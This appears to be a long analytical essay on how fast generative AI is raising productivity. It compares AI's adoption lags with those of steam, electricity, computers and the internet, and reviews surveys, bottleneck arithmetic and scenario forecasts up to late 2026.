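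In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) review a wider range of evidence and reach a compatible conclusion. They find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge its effects on employment and national productivity to be small so far, and attribute the recent productivity pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

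AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Carollo and colleagues describe a sharp rise in spending on data centres and their equipment, which has pushed up the price of memory chips and added noticeably to inflation. AI companies now account for a visible part of the software industry's output. These effects come mostly from building and selling AI rather than from using it. When a bank buys chatbot subscriptions, the AI company's revenue rises immediately, whether or not the bank's staff get more done.

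### Have the gains begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, estimated in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice its average over the previous decade. A government revision had sharply lowered the estimate of new jobs, while output held up. Brynjolfsson took the productivity growth as a sign that the economy was moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it, which is when a J-curve turns upwards.

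The economist Alex Imas first wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in studies of individual tasks were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026 he added that the revised figures were "showing signs of AI productivity gains", though he did not consider the matter settled.

Frey disagreed in May. He wrote that productivity had risen by only 0.2 percent over the year, according to a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder when demand is strong. He argues that people have to check AI's work, which uses up some of the time it saves. In customer support, where answers are easy to check, a large study found that an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14 percent. Frey expects much smaller gains in law or medicine, where mistakes are expensive and harder to spot.

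Both sides rely on national figures, which can change for many reasons. Data on separate industries are more informative, because an effect of AI should be strongest where people use it most. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that industries with more AI adoption have had faster productivity growth. But they also find that a small group of industries produced most of the pickup since late 2022, and that AI adoption explains little of it. Industries that adopt AI quickly may also have been growing faster for other reasons.

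The results fit a small contribution from AI better than either no effect or an AI-driven boom. Brynjolfsson may be right that the gains have started, but AI can hardly explain most of the acceleration he describes. The 1.3-point increase in growth, from 1.4 to 2.7 percent a year, is more than twice the upper estimate of AI's contribution based on the time workers say they save. Frey's 0.2 percent is weak evidence that AI has had no effect, because adjusting for how hard people and machines work is difficult and one year's result can be misleading.

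### Evidence from firms and payrolls

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about AI's effects on their firms. Central banks and a university asked them identical questions between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent, or slightly less than half a point a year, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent.

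That finding can be true even if workers are right that AI saves them time, though the two seem to conflict. A saving of 2 percent is less than an hour a week, which an executive could easily miss. Some of the time saved may also never lead to extra output for the firm.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, got more positive answers from American executives, who reported gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. However, the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Company accounts also show little sign of a general effect so far. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports figures from the investment firm Apollo showing that revenue per worker and profit margins were flat at large American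 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

The most direct test of a J-curve in AI, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), covers a period before 2022. Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues used Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of American manufacturers in 2017 and 2021 to test whether factories that adopted AI in production, for example to inspect parts or predict breakdowns, became more productive than others.

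Factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. A simple comparison showed a loss of 1.33 percentage points. This probably understates the loss, because factories that expect to benefit are more likely to adopt AI, and correcting for that raised the estimate to around 60 points. A loss that large is hard to believe as an average for ordinary factories, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The adopters also held more half-finished goods and bought more robots, both signs that they were rearranging production.

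The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, if they survived. The pattern resembles MacroMed's trouble with its computer-controlled machines, but it does not show how long a J-curve lasts for generative AI, which a firm can try without changing its production line.

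*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, links two surveys of Danish workers, from late 2023 and 2024, to official records of their pay and hours, which avoids relying on people's impressions. It covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to chatbots, including teaching, accounting and programming. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workers before and after chatbots arrived. To separate the effect of using chatbots from differences between people who use them and people who don't, they also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers didn't.

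Users said they saved about 3 percent of their time, but neither earnings nor recorded hours changed noticeably in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. This is good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay or working time within about two years. It is weaker evidence about productivity, because the records would not show whether workers got more done in the same hours for the same pay. The data also come from a period before AI agents were common.

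*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records of millions of American workers from ADP, a large payroll company. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even within the same firm. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline, and pay changed little. Some of the fall may have other causes, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

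Tabarrok reports that in the Census Bureau's survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had made no difference to their employment over six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased their employment, and 2 percent said it had reduced it.

### Four years in

ChatGPT was a product the public could use immediately, so its closest earlier equivalents are Edison's first sales of electricity in 1882, the IBM personal computer of 1981 and the opening of the internet to commercial use in 1995.

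| | Start | Use about four years later | Effect on national productivity by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | less than 0.3% of factory drive | none |
| Personal computer | 1981 | 8.2% of households had a computer (1984) | none visible |
| Internet | 1995 | between 18% (1997) and 41.5% (2000) of households | part of the 1995–2004 surge, but impossible to separate |
| Generative AI | 2022 | 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 | small and disputed |

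By this comparison, generative AI has spread faster than all three. According to the tracker, it also reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. But ChatGPT had a large advantage, because people could use it for free on a phone or computer they already owned, while a personal computer user in 1981 had to buy the machine.

If the count starts with the transformer in 2017 instead, AI is nine years old. The internet was in 54.7 percent of American households by 2003, eight years after it opened commercially, so AI would be only slightly ahead of the internet.

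AI's lead over electricity is even smaller when measured by intensity of use. For electricity, the measure is the share of factory power that came from electric motors. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work hours in which people use it, which is 5.3 percent. Motors took about 17 years from 1882 to get close to 5 percent, while AI took four. But 5 percent is still an early stage of adoption, and motors had little visible effect on national productivity when they reached it.

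The economist Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote the executive survey, says that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes him as adding that major technologies usually need more than ten years. His claim holds for steam engines, electric motors and computers. It holds for the internet only if the starting date is well before 1995, the year the productivity surge began.

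Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls the spread of generative AI "totally normal" and even boring. Vinsel argues that a few enthusiasts show what is possible, and everyone else waits until a tool is plainly useful and easy to learn. This describes the process well, and the large differences between people in the same job support it. But the speed is not normal, since none of the earlier technologies reached most adults within four years of going on sale.

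### The four dates

Generative AI was first used commercially in 2020, with GPT-3. Google already used a transformer in its search engine, but that one did not write text. Whether generative AI has reached majority use depends on which group is counted. More than half of American adults use it, and Enterprise DNA cites an estimate that adult use passed half within three years of ChatGPT's release. Among workers, the share is near half, with some surveys putting it above and others below. The Census Bureau finds that about a quarter of firms use it.

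Brynjolfsson dates the start of the productivity effect to 2025, whereas Frey and the Federal Reserve economists think it is not yet visible in the national figures.

| | Counting from the transformer | Counting from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 2017 | 2022 |
| First commercial use | 2020 | 2022 |
| Majority use | about 2025 (American adults); not reached by firms | about 2025 (American adults); not reached by firms |
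| Productivity effect | 2025 at the earliest; disputed | 2025 at the earliest; disputed |
| Lag from invention to the start of the productivity effect | about 8 years, or more than 9 | about 3 years, or more than 4 |

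## What caused the delays, and which causes apply to AI

The table compares the five technologies and gives an earlier and a later invention date for each. Each lag starts from the later date. For AI, that date is 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and the AI entries below it describe generative AI.

| | Steam | Electricity | Computer | Internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention (earlier date) | 1712 | 1831 | 1945 | 1969 | 1956 |
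| Invention (later date) | 1769 | 1881 | about 1970 | about 1991 | 2017 |
| First commercial use | 1775 | 1882 | 1971 | early 1990s | 2020 |
| Majority use | early 1830s | by 1919 | late 1990s | 2001–2003 | about 2025 (American adults) |
| Productivity effect | 1830–1850 | 1919–1929 | about 1995–2004 | no separate date | 2025 at the earliest; disputed |
| Lag to majority use | about 60 years | about 40 years | under 30 years | about 10 years | about 8 years |
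| Lag to productivity effect | about 60 to 80 years | about 40 years | about 25 years | at least 4 years | at least 8 years |

At first, few people had reason to buy steam engines, electricity or computers, and the productivity effects of each came around the time it reached majority use. But the lags got shorter, partly because each technology could build on earlier ones. Computers ran on the existing electricity supply, the internet connected existing computers over existing telephone lines, and AI reached people through the internet.

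Most American adults use AI, but its effect on productivity is still in dispute. This seems to break the pattern mostly because AI use is counted in people, whereas majority use of steam or electricity means more than half of all power. Workers use generative AI for only about 5 percent of their hours.

### A poor or expensive early product

Steam is the clearest example of a technology that was delayed because it wasn't good enough. Newcomen's engine burned too much coal for most users, and in a Lancashire mill steam power cost the same in 1830 as in 1800. For some jobs the steam engine never became good enough. Roots of Progress notes that steam engines stayed too heavy for widespread use on farms, where they would have damaged the soil. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, and tractors became common only with the internal combustion engine.

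AI is not expensive to try, but people disagree about whether it is good enough. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that firms have been slow to use AI because models lack the abilities most jobs require. He calls talk of slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for the models' shortcomings.

Patel thinks the main ability AI lacks is learning on the job. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. He argues that a new employee learns these from a few corrections, while training a separate model for each would cost more than it saved.

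Patel also cites low revenue as evidence that the models are the problem. He writes that if AI could do what office workers do, firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on it, and that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude short of that. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. He puts office workers' pay at tens of trillions of dollars a year, and Anthropic alone was earning about $10 billion a year by the start of 2026, or one three-thousandth of $30 trillion. Low revenue can't show that the models are the problem, though, because it could also result from customers being slow to adopt AI.

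Unreliable products are better evidence for his view. *Lab vs. Life* cites a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

This cause applies to AI, but AI is improving much faster than steam engines did. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models' scores on a test of operating a computer had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in fifteen months. How long the cause lasts depends on whether better versions of today's models will be enough or some jobs need a new invention, as ploughing did. Patel thinks human-level learning on the job may take another five to ten years. A writer in Interconnects replies that developers can get much of the benefit by giving models better access to a user's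 records.

### Missing infrastructure

Electricity depended on power stations and transmission lines, and most factories waited to electrify until these made power cheap. AI companies could use networks and devices people already had. A company that finishes a new model can offer it to hundreds of millions of people the same day.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept this but think it makes only a small difference. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that "deployment is not diffusion", because people may have access to a tool without using it. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

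The guide also reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically between them and faster models. Presumably, many people had not known when to select a thinking model, or that they could. OpenAI solved that problem with one update, but a supplier of electric motors could not have converted a factory full of shafts and belts that way.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, faster than Facebook or Netflix. Both had reasons to grow more slowly, since a social network is of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, which suggests that most of the first users tried it out of curiosity. ChatGPT has since passed a billion users, so curiosity cannot explain most of its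 growth.

AI does need new data centres. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that these take a year or two to build or reserve, so his company has to order computing power before it knows what customers will want. If it committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and earned only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. AI companies therefore have reason to build less than they expect to need. This could hold back the use of AI for a few years, but is unlikely to do so for forty.

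### The need to redesign work

The large gains from electrifying factories came from new layouts, decades after the first motors. American factories that adopted AI before 2022 became less productive at first, which is a sign of the same problem. Much of what a firm knows about its own work is also unwritten, so an AI system cannot simply read it.

But AI can help install itself, which no earlier general-purpose technology could do; an electric motor, for example, could not draw up a new floor plan. Amodei gives the example of a company whose old code-checking software does not work with a new AI tool. The AI can rewrite that software, although an employee still has to notice the problem, ask for the change and grant the right security permissions.

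This helps more in some types of work than in others. Programmers keep nearly everything in files, so a model can read in minutes what a new employee might need months to learn. Patel suspects this is why AI progressed quickly in programming, and that few other jobs have such a complete written record. He has built AI tools to pick the best clips from interview transcripts, a task that involves only text. He rates their work seven out of ten but still hires people because he can't teach the tools his preferences over time.

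Some redesign also requires people to agree. An AI system can draft a new division of duties between two departments in a minute, but their managers may take a year to agree on it. This cause of delay therefore still applies to AI, though less to work that is already done on a computer and controlled by one person or team.

### Durable old equipment

Factory owners kept their steam engines because they had already paid for them. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives the modern example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it.

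Old software has stayed in use for a similar reason. Replacing it could take years, and customers got nothing new in the meantime. The conversion of a program called Bun in 2026 suggests that AI has made replacing software much faster.

Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and its developers kept finding errors in how it handled memory. Rust, another language, prevents many such errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that converting Bun to Rust would have taken a small team a full year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He did it in 11 days using Anthropic's model Claude.

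Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel, and at least two other copies checked each piece of code for mistakes. At first the copies kept undoing one another's work, so he had to change their instructions. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked until they had repaired it. They finished when the new version passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

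Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had an interest in the result. But Anthropic relied on the new version in its own programming tool, Claude Code, from 17 June, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports finding convincing signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

The conversion began on 4 May and reached Claude Code's users 44 days later, about eight times faster than if it had taken a year. The writing took 11 days, which is 33 times faster than a year. Ordinary Bun users were still waiting in mid-July, when the latest full release was the old version.

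The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded from the rewrite of Bun that programming languages no longer lock a project in. That seems right for projects with good tests. Bun's million checks gave Claude an exact specification for the new program, and they worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. An old system at a bank or a hospital may have few tests, and its behaviour may depend on other systems that nobody has documented. A mistake there could lose money or injure a patient before anyone noticed.

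Sumner also deliberately kept Bun's design the same, much as the Connecticut textile mill replaced its steam engine with a motor and kept all the shafts. The Bun project shows that AI can quickly replace an old system with an equivalent one, but it doesn't show that an organisation will soon find a better way to work. Physical equipment, such as radar stations and lorries, still costs as much to replace as before.

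### Scarce skills

Factories had to wait for engineers who knew how to design for electricity, and in 2000 firms outside big cities struggled to find specialists who could build online ordering systems. People need less training to start using AI, because they can give it instructions in ordinary language.

Using AI well is harder. Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process. One expert did the work of a team, but someone without his knowledge would probably have failed. AI therefore reduces the number of specialists a project needs, but those specialists can still be hard to find.

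AI companies are trying to supply the missing skills themselves. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. The Detroit Edison Company did much the same for electric motors in 1905. A lack of skills still delays AI, but probably less than it delayed electricity.

### Law and liability

Law played a small part in the earlier delays. A factory owner who wanted to install motors in 1900 did not need a regulator to approve the new layout. Law contributed most clearly to the internet's delay, because the legal standing of online contracts was uncertain until 2000.

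Rules may hold AI back more than they held back any earlier technology, because the economy now has many more of them. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after incidents in construction zones and around police vehicles. In medicine, doctors are liable for mistakes, and professional codes and rules on medical devices limit what they can leave to software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Those figures are old, but they show that most doctors can use AI without it much changing their most important decisions.

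New drugs have to pass clinical trials, which can take years however quickly AI designs the drug. Amodei makes the same point with the COVID-19 vaccines, which took a year and a half to reach everyone even though governments were in a great hurry. Regulation is the hardest cause of delay to predict, because rules can change and a law that delays AI for ten years in one country may not exist in another.

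### The argument that people set the pace

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor combine several of these causes into one argument. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products, their adoption by users, and the wider changes in organisations and law that make them productive. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better AI mainly speeds up the first two. People still change their habits, and organisations their structure, at about the speed they always have. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore forecast that large economic effects will take decades.

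Their 2025 guide adds that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier technologies have already made many tasks efficient, and the remaining delays often come from regulations or other outside constraints. In competitive fields, the gains may also cancel out. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, the case won't end any sooner.

Because the argument is about adoption, progress in AI is not evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that their essay became more popular after GPT-5 disappointed people, and wrote that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of the essay either. A large organisation or a whole industry reorganising around AI within a few years would be evidence against the argument.

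They allow one exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In the 2025 guide they mostly dismiss it, arguing that the limits lie outside the technology, but concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. The exception is more prominent in Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), which defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and gives recursive self-improvement as the example. He still doesn't expect any single laboratory achievement to put everyone out of work.

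In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will test how close AI is to improving itself (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues still believe that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will.

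The exception fits poorly with the argument. If organisational limits hold AI back, faster invention should make little difference unless sufficiently capable AI can remove those limits, either by doing the reorganising itself or by running firms that need much less of it. Anyone who allows the exception accepts that this is possible, so the remaining disagreement is about how capable AI would have to be.

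Critics object to comparing AI with electricity at all. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that how slowly institutions adopt a technology is little evidence about the technology itself. It also argues that AI imitates thinking, whereas earlier technologies helped people think, and that better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which became widely used within years. That comparison is fair for a chatbot, which a person can start using alone, but not for AI in a hospital.

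In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that AI differs from a machine such as the car because it could also do any new jobs it creates. This follows if AI can do everything better than people, as theahura assumes. But the argument includes no dates, so it could be correct even if AI can't do this until 2080.

### AI as labour, and firms without old habits

A firm has to rearrange its work around new equipment, but a new employee mostly fits into work that already exists. Patel argues that human-level AI would be like an employee and even easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers find it hard to tell good applicants from bad ones, but they could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately.

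If AI can fill a job as a new employee would, it could avoid much of the delay from redesign and old equipment, because a firm would only need to give it an account and a manager. The legal obstacles would remain, because AI cannot hold a licence or take responsibility for a mistake as an employee can.

When Patel put the argument to him, Amodei said he expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He said a programmer at a big company can set up Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, yet start-ups adopt such products many months earlier. A big company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff. Its leaders have to decide that the tool is worth, say, $50 million, and then explain to managers how 3,000 programmers will start using it.

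This is good evidence against the strong form of Patel's view. Both kinds of company can buy the same model, so the abilities it lacks cannot explain why one kind buys it months after the other. Amodei has a reason to make his products sound popular, but not to admit that customers are slow. But he also said that big companies were adopting Claude Code faster than Anthropic's earlier products, and sometimes skipping their usual purchasing steps, because it was so useful. Better AI apparently also shortens the organisational delay.

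Patel and Amodei disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that diffusion might cause a slight slowdown, and Amodei agreed that current models are not at human level. Amodei guessed that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow one or two years later, or five at most.

Patel's explanation also differs from Narayanan's in what it implies about how quickly use will rise later, although both predict modest effects for now. Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* describes a "patient" camp that expects both technical flaws and the difficulty of managing change to slow AI down. If the flaws matter most, use could rise very quickly once developers fix them, but it will keep rising gradually if managing change matters most.

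Slow firms may also lose customers to faster ones. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha reports Amodei's argument that start-ups will help established companies use AI and will replace those that still can't. The history of electricity gives this some support. Japan's small workshops took up electric motors quickly because many had no steam engines to write off.

New firms can be slow to take business from established ones. After 1995, online sales took about 24 years to reach a tenth of American retail, partly because new sellers needed warehouses, delivery networks and customers' trust. An AI start-up that sells software or advertising needs few such things and could displace its rivals quickly, but one that wants to replace a hospital would probably take longer because it needs buildings, licences and nurses.

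### How one slow task limits the whole

Even where firms adopt AI quickly, the tasks it does not speed up limit the gain. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, 80 for design and paperwork and 20 for safety tests. AI makes the design and paperwork ten times faster but leaves the tests as they were:

80 / 10 + 20 = 28 days

The company now works about 3.6 times as fast, not ten times. If AI did its part instantly, the product would still take 20 days, so the company could never work more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law:

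overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI affects, and s is how many times faster AI makes the work in that share. The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

Amodei cited Amdahl's law to explain the gains at his company, Anthropic. By February 2026 AI was writing at least 90 percent of its code, but he estimated that AI had sped up the company's work by only 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If AI had made coding instantaneous, a 20 percent speed-up would mean that coding had previously taken only a sixth of the company's working time. More likely, AI sped up a larger share of the work by a smaller amount.

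The slow task also becomes more important as the other tasks get faster. In the example, safety tests take 20 percent of the time before AI and 71 percent after. Making the AI twice as fast again would save only four more days, while halving the length of the tests would save ten, so the company has more reason to improve its tests than it did before AI. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to look for similar improvements in clinical trials, and to ask whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing.

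Amdahl's law limits the size of the gain more than its timing. As soon as the company in the example uses AI, it becomes 3.6 times as fast, and even a much smaller gain would be noticeable if many companies made it. The productivity surge from computers, for comparison, added only about one percentage point to annual growth. Bottlenecks are therefore a better argument against explosive growth than against an early effect on productivity. The exception is work that has no value until the slow task is finished. For example, a drug that AI designs in a week doesn't help patients until it has passed its trials.

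## Forecasting AI's impact from the historical record

Many forecasts skip the causes of delay and simply assume that AI will take as long as some earlier technology did. The calculation is a single addition:

year of AI's effect = AI's starting date + lag of the earlier technology

A forecaster has to choose a starting date for AI, an end point, and a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate the lag. In this table, the end point is when the technology begins to affect productivity.

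| Source of the lag | Lag | AI starts in 1956 | AI starts in 2017 | AI starts in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The popular rule | 40 to 100 years | 1996–2056 | 2057–2117 | 2062–2122 |
| Steam, from Watt's patent | 61 to 81 years | 2017–2037 | 2078–2098 | 2083–2103 |
| Electricity, from the first power stations | 38 years | 1994 | 2055 | 2060 |
| Computers, from the first microprocessor on sale | 24 years | 1980 | 2041 | 2046 |

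Two of these forecasts have already failed, because AI had no visible effect on productivity in 1980 or 1994. Anyone who uses the lag of computers or electricity therefore has to count from a date later than 1956.

The comparison is fairer if every technology starts at the same stage. The productivity surge from electricity began 37 years after Edison's first sales in 1882, and the surge from computers began 14 years after the IBM personal computer was released in 1981. Adding those lags to ChatGPT's release in 2022 gives 2059 and 2036, so the two forecasts are 23 years apart even with matching starting points.

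When people repeat a forecast, they can easily leave out which end point it refers to. Someone who hears "2062" may think it is the year when most people will use AI, but most American adults were already using it by about 2025.

### What three cases can support

Suppose that AI's lag comes from the same distribution as those of steam, electricity and computers. AI's lag is then equally likely to be the shortest of the four, the second shortest, the third or the longest. It has a one-in-four chance of being under 24 years and a one-in-four chance of being over 61. In general, the chance that a new case falls within the range of n earlier ones is:

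(n − 1) / (n + 1)

With three past cases, the chance that the next one falls within their range is 50 percent. On that basis, counting from 2022, AI would have an even chance of starting to affect productivity between 2046 and 2083. A range with a 90 percent chance of being right would require 19 cases.

The lags also got shorter each time, from 61 years to 38 to 24, each about 63 percent of the one before. If that continued, AI's lag would be 15 years and end in 2037. But three numbers in random order will be descending one time in six, and this order depends on the choice of starting dates. If computers are counted from ENIAC, their lag is about 50 years, longer than electricity's, and the lags no longer get shorter each time.

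The cases are also all successes. Suppose three of ten promising inventions transform the economy, after 24, 38 and 61 years, and the other seven never do. A historian who studies only the three finds an average lag of 41 years. But a forecaster judging one of the ten when it was new should have said that it would probably never transform the economy. Leaving out failures therefore makes forecasts too confident, and definitions that require a long disruption make the lags look too long.

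### Forecasts of economic growth

Robin Hanson uses history to forecast that AI will take effect slowly, and he thinks one can do this without following the technical details. In Overcoming Bias, he counts four cycles since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose and fell together. Three ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the fourth to end soon. Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype at the time.

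His forecast can in principle be tested against his two measures, the growth of national output (GDP) and the share of people who work, but he gives no year and doesn't define a "noticeable" effect. Computers took about 25 years to have a noticeable effect if one extra percentage point of growth counts, but they never had one if the effect has to be as large as the industrial revolution's.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5 percent a year in every group. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

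An extra half a percentage point would be about half the acceleration in labour productivity during the late 1990s. Some of the expected increase may reflect optimism about things other than AI. The survey also closed at the end of February 2026, so respondents had not seen most of that year's progress.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, works out the consequences of three sets of assumptions. It stresses that these scenarios are not predictions and gives no probabilities for them.

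| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
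| Annual GDP growth (2.0% without AI) | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | – | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

A rough version of their calculation multiplies the share of tasks done with AI by the gain on each task and by labour's 60 percent share of national income. In the modest scenario, with the 35 percent gain expressed as a logarithm (0.30), total factor productivity rises by:

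0.04 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percent

The full model gives the same figure. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in more equipment. In the extreme scenario, the rough method gives 14.4 percent and the full model 13.4.

The model assumes a speed of diffusion, so its scenarios can't show whether AI will spread slowly, but they can be compared with the spread of electric motors in American factories from 1899 to 1919. At that speed, a technology following a logistic curve would take about 5 years to go from 10 to 20 percent and 17 years to go from 10 to 60 percent. Even the modest scenario has AI going from 10 to 20 percent in three and a half years, somewhat faster than electric motors did. The extreme scenario has it going from 10 to 60 percent in the same time, about five times as fast as electric motors.

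An earlier Anthropic estimate depends just as heavily on how fast AI spreads. TIME reports that the company's researchers thought existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if AI spread fully within ten years. If the same total gain took forty years, it would add about 0.45 points a year.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save, then ran the answers through their model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, more than twice the public's answer when the earlier survey asked about growth directly. People may not realise how much growth their expectations imply, or the model may overestimate growth. The comparison is also imperfect because only 3,259 respondents answered every question the model needed.

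The scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so current data can't show which one is most accurate. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could make that clear.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI capabilities. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) defines a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as AI good enough that an AI company would rather rely on it alone for research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters think AI will probably reach this level in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

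In August, even the most aggressive forecaster among Lifland and colleagues gave only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 percent.

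Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further, writing that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment.

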